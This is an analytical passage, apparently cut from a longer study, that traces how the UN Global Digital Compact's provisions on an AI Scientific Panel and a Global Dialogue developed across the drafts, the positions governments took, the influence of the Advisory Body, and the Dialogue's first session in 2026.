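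If nobody changed the AI section after that, the link between the Panel and the Dialogue disappeared in Rev.4, some time between 11 July and 27 August. The sentence about the Advisory Body's recommendations on a global fund would also have been in the draft by 27 August, three weeks before the Advisory Body published its final report. Negotiators would then have known in advance what it was going to propose, which is plausible given the part Gill's office played in both processes. Someone may instead have added the sentence in the last two weeks, but that fits poorly with Fair's account of delegations refusing to reopen the text.

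### Seven recommendations, most of them already in the draft

The zero draft makes it much harder to argue that governments took up the experts' ideas in a weaker form. A reader might draw that conclusion from comparing only the final report with the adopted Compact, because the two overlap a good deal.

| Final report, 19 September | Closest match in the zero draft, 1 April | Adopted Compact, 22 September | Result, measured against the report |
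|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Panel with six-monthly reports and early warnings | Panel with no schedule for reports (para. 56a) | Adopted in outline, details deferred |
| 2. Policy dialogue twice a year | Annual dialogue | Dialogue with no stated frequency or task (para. 56b) | Adopted in outline, details deferred |
| 3. AI standards exchange | Appeal to standards bodies to harmonise AI standards | Appeal to standards bodies to collaborate (para. 58) | Weakened |
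| 4. Capacity development network | Partnerships on training, data and computing power | Similar partnerships, but no network (paras. 60–62) | Weakened |
| 5. Global fund for AI | Fund with a $100 million target | Request for financing options (para. 63) | Deferred |
| 6. Global AI data framework | Talks on standards for data in general | No framework for AI training data | Absent |
| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | Secretariat office for digital issues | Request for a proposal for a digital office (para. 72) | Deferred, with a wider remit |

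Some of these matches are loose. An appeal to standards bodies is very different from an exchange with its own register, and an office for all digital issues might give AI little attention. The closest match to the data framework was a working group on data governance, which was not specifically about AI. In Rev.3, the co-facilitators assigned it to the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development.

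Still, in April the co-facilitators had proposed something similar to every recommendation. Their proposal for the fund was much more concrete than the one governments adopted after the experts reported.

### What the dates rule out

The zero draft included both the Panel and the dialogue more than five months before the final report came out, so the clause cannot have come from that report. The experts could have shown the co-facilitators an early version before April, but this is unlikely, since the experts were still receiving comments on their interim report in late March.

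The phrase "in the margins" appears in Rev.1, four months before the experts used it in their recommendation. The Dialogue clause had nearly reached its final form by 11 July. The only substantive change after that removed the link to the Panel, which took the clause further from what the experts recommended.

In some respects, the experts' proposal looks more like Rev.3 than like the zero draft. They recommended a meeting for governments and other stakeholders, held alongside existing UN meetings. Rev.3 had included all of this ten weeks before they published. They may have adapted their recommendation to what governments already seemed willing to accept, especially since they wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within a year. But diplomats often use phrases such as "in the margins", so the shared wording is only weak evidence of borrowing.

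The interim report came early enough that it could have influenced the zero draft. The draft gave the Panel the same six-month schedule that the experts had suggested in the interim report. It also lists what international AI governance should do: promote scientific consensus, make norms and safety standards compatible, build capacity and share benefits. This list roughly follows the first five of the interim report's seven functions, in the same order. The last two, emergency response and enforcement, have no real counterpart in the drafts apart from the Panel's early warnings, which the co-facilitators removed after six weeks.

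The interim report contains no equally close match for the zero draft's dialogue, and it gives AI safety institutes no special role.

### Changes without names attached

In the letter accompanying Rev.1, the co-facilitators said only that they had drawn on oral and written input from member states and observers, including the first reading on 2 and 3 May (IISD, 2024). They did not explain why the dialogue had become a Contact Group. ICT4Peace's complaint about missing intergovernmental forums fits the change well, but there is no evidence that the co-facilitators acted on it.

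Governments' motives are also hard to determine. A government that wanted "annual" removed might have opposed regular UN meetings on AI, worried about the cost, or preferred to settle the frequency in 2025. The Assembly's later decision to hold the Dialogue every year is compatible with all three. Delegations also trade concessions across the whole text, so a state may give up a phrase it likes on AI to get one it needs on data or human rights.

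## Who pressed for the changes, and how the commitment was carried out

At the end of February 2024, a month before the zero draft, the co-facilitators had published no proposal on AI, only a "placeholder pending ongoing discussions" in their outline of the Compact. In the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), Uganda's delegate asked them why. He wanted the UN to lead on AI governance, and he thought the Advisory Body's final report might contain recommendations that the Compact could use.

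### Doubts about new bodies

When the co-facilitators presented the zero draft on 5 April, most speakers praised it, but many doubted that the UN needed new bodies for AI. The United Kingdom was the most explicit. According to the transcript published by Digital Watch, its delegate wanted more detail and discussion before governments created permanent structures "such as the Scientific Panel and an annual global dialogue". Canada was "deeply concerned" about the number and size of the new institutions and funds. The European Union asked what they would cost and how they would relate to the Technology Envoy's office. The EU was interested in the Panel but thought that forums outside the UN were already well ahead on risk assessment and incident reporting. The United States did not mention the Panel or the dialogue by name, but asked for rigorous analysis before anyone recommended a UN role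 in governing AI, and preferred to support existing UN bodies.

Uganda, again speaking for the G77 and China, called the AI proposals "a good basis" and repeated that the UN should lead. China added that the UN should be the "main channel" for global AI governance. Even so, the G77 and China would consider new bodies only if they filled a gap or reinforced existing arrangements, because the UN was short of money. Russia did not speak at the meeting.

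Costa Rica's delegate welcomed the Panel, the dialogue and the fund, but asked where governments would take the decisions that the Panel and the dialogue were supposed to inform. Costa Rica wanted a dedicated body for research and development on technologies such as AI. The co-facilitators never added one, and the delegate's question still applies to the Dialogue.

The American position had hardened by July, or at least become more widely known. In *Who will control the internet?*, an article for the development news site Devex, Lynch (2024) quoted a confidential US paper that objected to new UN bodies. The US government had made the same objection in its feedback on the Advisory Body's interim report, and the paper Lynch quoted may have been that feedback or a document based on it.

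The European Union was more selective. In the *EU Statement* (2024), delivered on 1 July, its ambassador welcomed the co-facilitators' revisions to the proposals for new bodies in Rev.2 and looked forward to discussing the Panel, but did not mention the Dialogue. He still saw no added value in the AI fund, which he expected to divert scarce money from existing programmes. The co-facilitators dropped the fund from Rev.3 ten days later. Because a voluntary fund depends on its donors, opposition from the EU and the United States was probably a major reason.

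### Objections from outside governments

Digital rights groups had mixed feelings about a new UN forum. Global Partners Digital agreed in its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024) that the UN could do useful work on AI governance, but asked governments not to pre-empt the Advisory Body, which was still consulting. It also wanted the UN to assess the effects on human rights before setting up any new body.

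The co-facilitators replaced the dialogue with a Contact Group in Rev.1, and the complaint shifted to who would attend. The Alliance for Universal Digital Rights (AUDRi), which campaigns for gender equality online, objected in its *Update on negotiations for the Global Digital Compact* (2024) that the Contact Group would "largely be a member-state affair".

People who work on internet governance worried more about duplication. On the ICANN mailing list, Alexander wrote on 16 May that some of the AI proposals in Rev.1 seemed unnecessary and that the planned UN office could cause problems. Chris Buckridge, writing from an ICANN board address, was more critical, arguing that the drafters treated internet governance as a narrow specialism even though the Internet Governance Forum already had a policy network on AI. He thought this encouraged new structures, some of which people would see as ranking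 above the Forum.

The argument became public in early July, when more than 30 internet pioneers and engineers, including Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, sent an open letter to Guterres and Gill. They warned that governments could use parts of the Compact to centralise control of the internet. According to Lynch, the letter was partly a response to amendments from the G77 and China, which would have given governments at the UN a "leading role" in internet governance and downgraded the Forum. The signatories were mainly concerned about the internet, but AI became part of the same dispute over whether states or a wider group should be in charge.

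### Who broke the silence in July

Observers' lists of the states that objected to Rev.3 differ. Surasky's blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) named the EU, the G77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to July 2024* (2024) counted more than ten states, and added Russia but left out Canada. Fiona Alexander, the mailing-list contributor and a former US Commerce Department official, named Canada and Japan alongside the other Western objectors in an article for CEPA, a think tank. She did not mention Russia or the G77, but Lynch reported that China and Russia had rejected the draft.

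All three lists include the United States, the EU, Australia and New Zealand. The evidence that the G77 and Russia objected is also good, but the evidence for Japan is weaker, since only Alexander named it.

AI was one of several disputed subjects. Surasky listed the contested passages as paragraphs 26 to 28 on internet governance, 49 to 56 on AI, and 63 to 72 on follow-up. The clause on the Panel and the Dialogue was in paragraph 55. DENIC described "new institutions for political discussions on artificial intelligence" as a main point of contention, which fits the Dialogue better than the Panel. A diplomat told Lynch that governments were still fighting over both.

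In DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor of internet policy, attributed the criticism of new AI institutions to Western governments, which also complained of too little support for the Internet Governance Forum. The G77's objections to the AI section are harder to identify. Its general position was that governments should lead, so it probably wanted a stronger role for states, while Western delegations wanted fewer new bodies. Both sides could accept a clause that promised a meeting without specifying its frequency or purpose.

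### Contacts between the experts and the negotiators

Some governments had heard about the interim report before the zero draft came out. The Austrian Parliament's *Interim report from the United Nations High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence/Presentation* (2024) records a presentation to an EU Council working party on 20 February, six weeks before the draft. At the April meeting, Romania's ambassador said the draft already contained some of the Advisory Body's proposals. Singapore, speaking for a group of small states, praised the co-facilitators for building on the experts' work and wanted to leave room for the final report.

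Australia and Canada were warier and, like Global Partners Digital, did not want the Compact to pre-empt the final report. Their worry suggests that the dialogue did not come from that report.

The experts' final recommendations reached negotiators before September. According to DENIC, the report leaked on 2 July, containing all seven recommendations and a proposal for a policy dialogue twice a year. Alexander described a draft dated 7 July. Lynch reported that the Advisory Body had circulated a draft summary, hoping governments would include its ideas in the Compact. An unnamed observer told him that Gill had released it to key players "in an effort to influence the GDC negotiations".

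The co-facilitators could therefore have read the recommendations before they issued Rev.3 on 11 July. If so, they did not follow the advice on frequency. The experts wanted two meetings a year, but the co-facilitators deleted the word "annual". They did readmit companies, researchers and civil society groups as full participants, as the experts recommended. But the EU had asked for a stronger role for these groups on 1 July, so either the experts or the EU may have prompted this change.

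The best evidence of the Advisory Body's influence is the reference to its proposed fund in the Compact's financing clause. The reference was added after Rev.3, when the experts' draft was already circulating. The experts were also promoting the draft openly. The United Nations' recording *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024) shows three of them briefing journalists on 27 August, the day the co-facilitators issued Rev.4.

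The Envoy's office may have been more directly involved in the drafting. DENIC reported that the office wrote the draft texts on behalf of the two co-facilitators. If this is right, the office that housed the experts' secretariat also wrote the negotiators' drafts, and ideas could have passed between the two groups without any formal briefing. It would also explain why, as Alexander complained, the experts' core proposals "mysteriously appeared" in the Compact while the experts were still debating them. She suspected a power grab by UN headquarters, but staff working on two related texts would produce the same result. DENIC does not say how it knew who wrote the drafts, and it dates the zero draft to the end of April, four weeks too late, so its account needs some caution.

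Later official descriptions are much vaguer. The UN Development Programme's *Annual narrative report DCF 2024* (2025) describes a project set up to support the Advisory Body and calls the body a "key contributor" to policy discussions on AI governance. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), an entry in a policy database, goes further and states that the final report's recommendations "provided inspiration" for governments adopting the Compact.

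A national contact point added that entry in July 2025, ten months after the summit, and gave no evidence for the claim. The entry also contains at least one obvious mistake, since it dates the end of the Advisory Body's work to October 2026, more than a year after the entry was last updated. "Inspiration" is a fair word for the financing clause but misleading for the Dialogue, because the co-facilitators had proposed a dialogue three months before the final report leaked.

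### The vote on 22 September

On the day of adoption, Russia made a last attempt to change the Pact by proposing an amendment that said the UN should not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State" and should avoid duplicating work. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) lists Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela as co-sponsors.

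The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Mexico supported the motion, noting that Russia had never raised the text during the negotiations. According to the United Nations' *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*, the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, so the Assembly never voted on the amendment itself. It then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote. Some press accounts do not clearly distinguish these steps.

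Russia then distanced itself from the consensus on both the Pact and the Compact. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, objected especially to the provisions on disarmament and the role of non-governmental organisations in the UN human rights office, TASS reported. Argentina also dissociated itself from the Compact, according to CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China*. Russia's stated complaints were not about the Dialogue, and no government forced a vote on it.

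### What governments settled in 2025

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the modalities and issued five drafts between March and July 2025. The main dispute was over what the Dialogue should produce. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes how the planned outcome became less ambitious. The third revision, in June, envisaged a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which in July became a declaration of "common understandings". Under the adopted text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments to agree on such understandings, which will serve only as input to a review of the Compact.

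The G77 and China had told the other delegations in June that they could not support the draft. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) explains that they wanted more help for developing countries with their own AI laws and policies, and that they put member states first. Global Partners Digital opposed an outcome negotiated only by states because it feared that other groups would lose influence. It also criticised the exclusion of military AI, because many systems have both civilian and military uses.

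On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. The Dialogue it created is close in form to the one proposed in Recommendation 2, but it meets half as often and has no explicit role in sharing information about incidents.

| Choice | Recommendation 2, September 2024 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
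| Place | Alongside UN meetings, including in the global South | Alongside UN meetings, alternating between Geneva and New York |
| AI incidents | Voluntary sharing of significant incidents | Not among the listed topics |
| Link to the Panel | Discussion of its reports "as appropriate" | Panel presents its annual report |
| Result | Exchange of views, with no power to adopt rules | Co-chairs' summary |

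States can still describe an incident under "lessons learned", but nobody has to set aside time for it. Of the experts' four purposes, incident sharing dealt most directly with danger, so its absence matters more than the loss of the second meeting.

Governments had removed the link to the Panel from the Compact, but it is now stronger than the experts had proposed. The Panel has 40 members, who serve in their personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. Each year they must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, and they can add thematic briefs. The co-facilitators' zero draft had included a duty to give early warnings, which governments did not restore.

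Funding remained a weakness. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources and invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, for example to cover travel for delegates from developing countries.

### The first session

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the July 2026 session, which was held alongside AI for Good. The G77 had thanked them in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) when consultations began in January. The co-chairs grouped the topics under four themes: AI's opportunities and wider effects, unequal access, safety and compatible rules, and human rights and oversight. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* called the session the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members.

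The Panel presented its first report, which its members had completed in three months, according to Xinhua. Panel member Song Haitao, of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, said that computing infrastructure and advanced models were unevenly distributed. *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a Chinese news report on the session, relayed his argument that many countries in the global South therefore lack the capacity to evaluate AI systems, audit their security and help set standards. He thought AI agents had widened the gap and that open-source models could help to close it.

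Governments disagreed about what the discussion should cover. EJIL: Talk! compared the written statements and found no reference to human rights in those from Japan, Türkiye, or the G77 and China, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. Many speakers called for coordination but said little about which forum should deal with threats to peace and security.

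Although the United States had let resolution 79/325 pass by consensus, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The title of a Brookings briefing on the following summer's meetings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), suggests that the two leading AI powers were still moving apart. A dialogue can continue in these conditions because it does not require either country to accept a rule, which is also why it cannot settle a dispute between them.

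Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* also notes that governments do not negotiate the co-chairs' summary, so it carries less political weight than an agreed text. A diplomat can quote the summary in a later negotiation, but another government can answer that it never accepted the wording.

The main case for the Dialogue is that all countries can attend. Global Partners Digital argues that a universal forum gives a say to countries outside the G7, the OECD and similar groups, and that the Panel gives them a common source of evidence. This benefits governments with few AI experts of their own, even if the meeting decides nothing.

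The assessment on EJIL: Talk! is also cautiously favourable. It describes the Dialogue as a place to compare rules made elsewhere and presents universal access to AI as the subject most likely to yield commitments. This is far from the zero draft's emphasis on safety and much closer to the G77's request in February 2024 for a leading UN role, capacity building and technology transfer.

Governments will have a chance to go further in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second session seek common understandings on priorities for AI governance. The results will inform the Assembly's review of the Compact, during its session beginning that September. In that review, governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue under their present terms.
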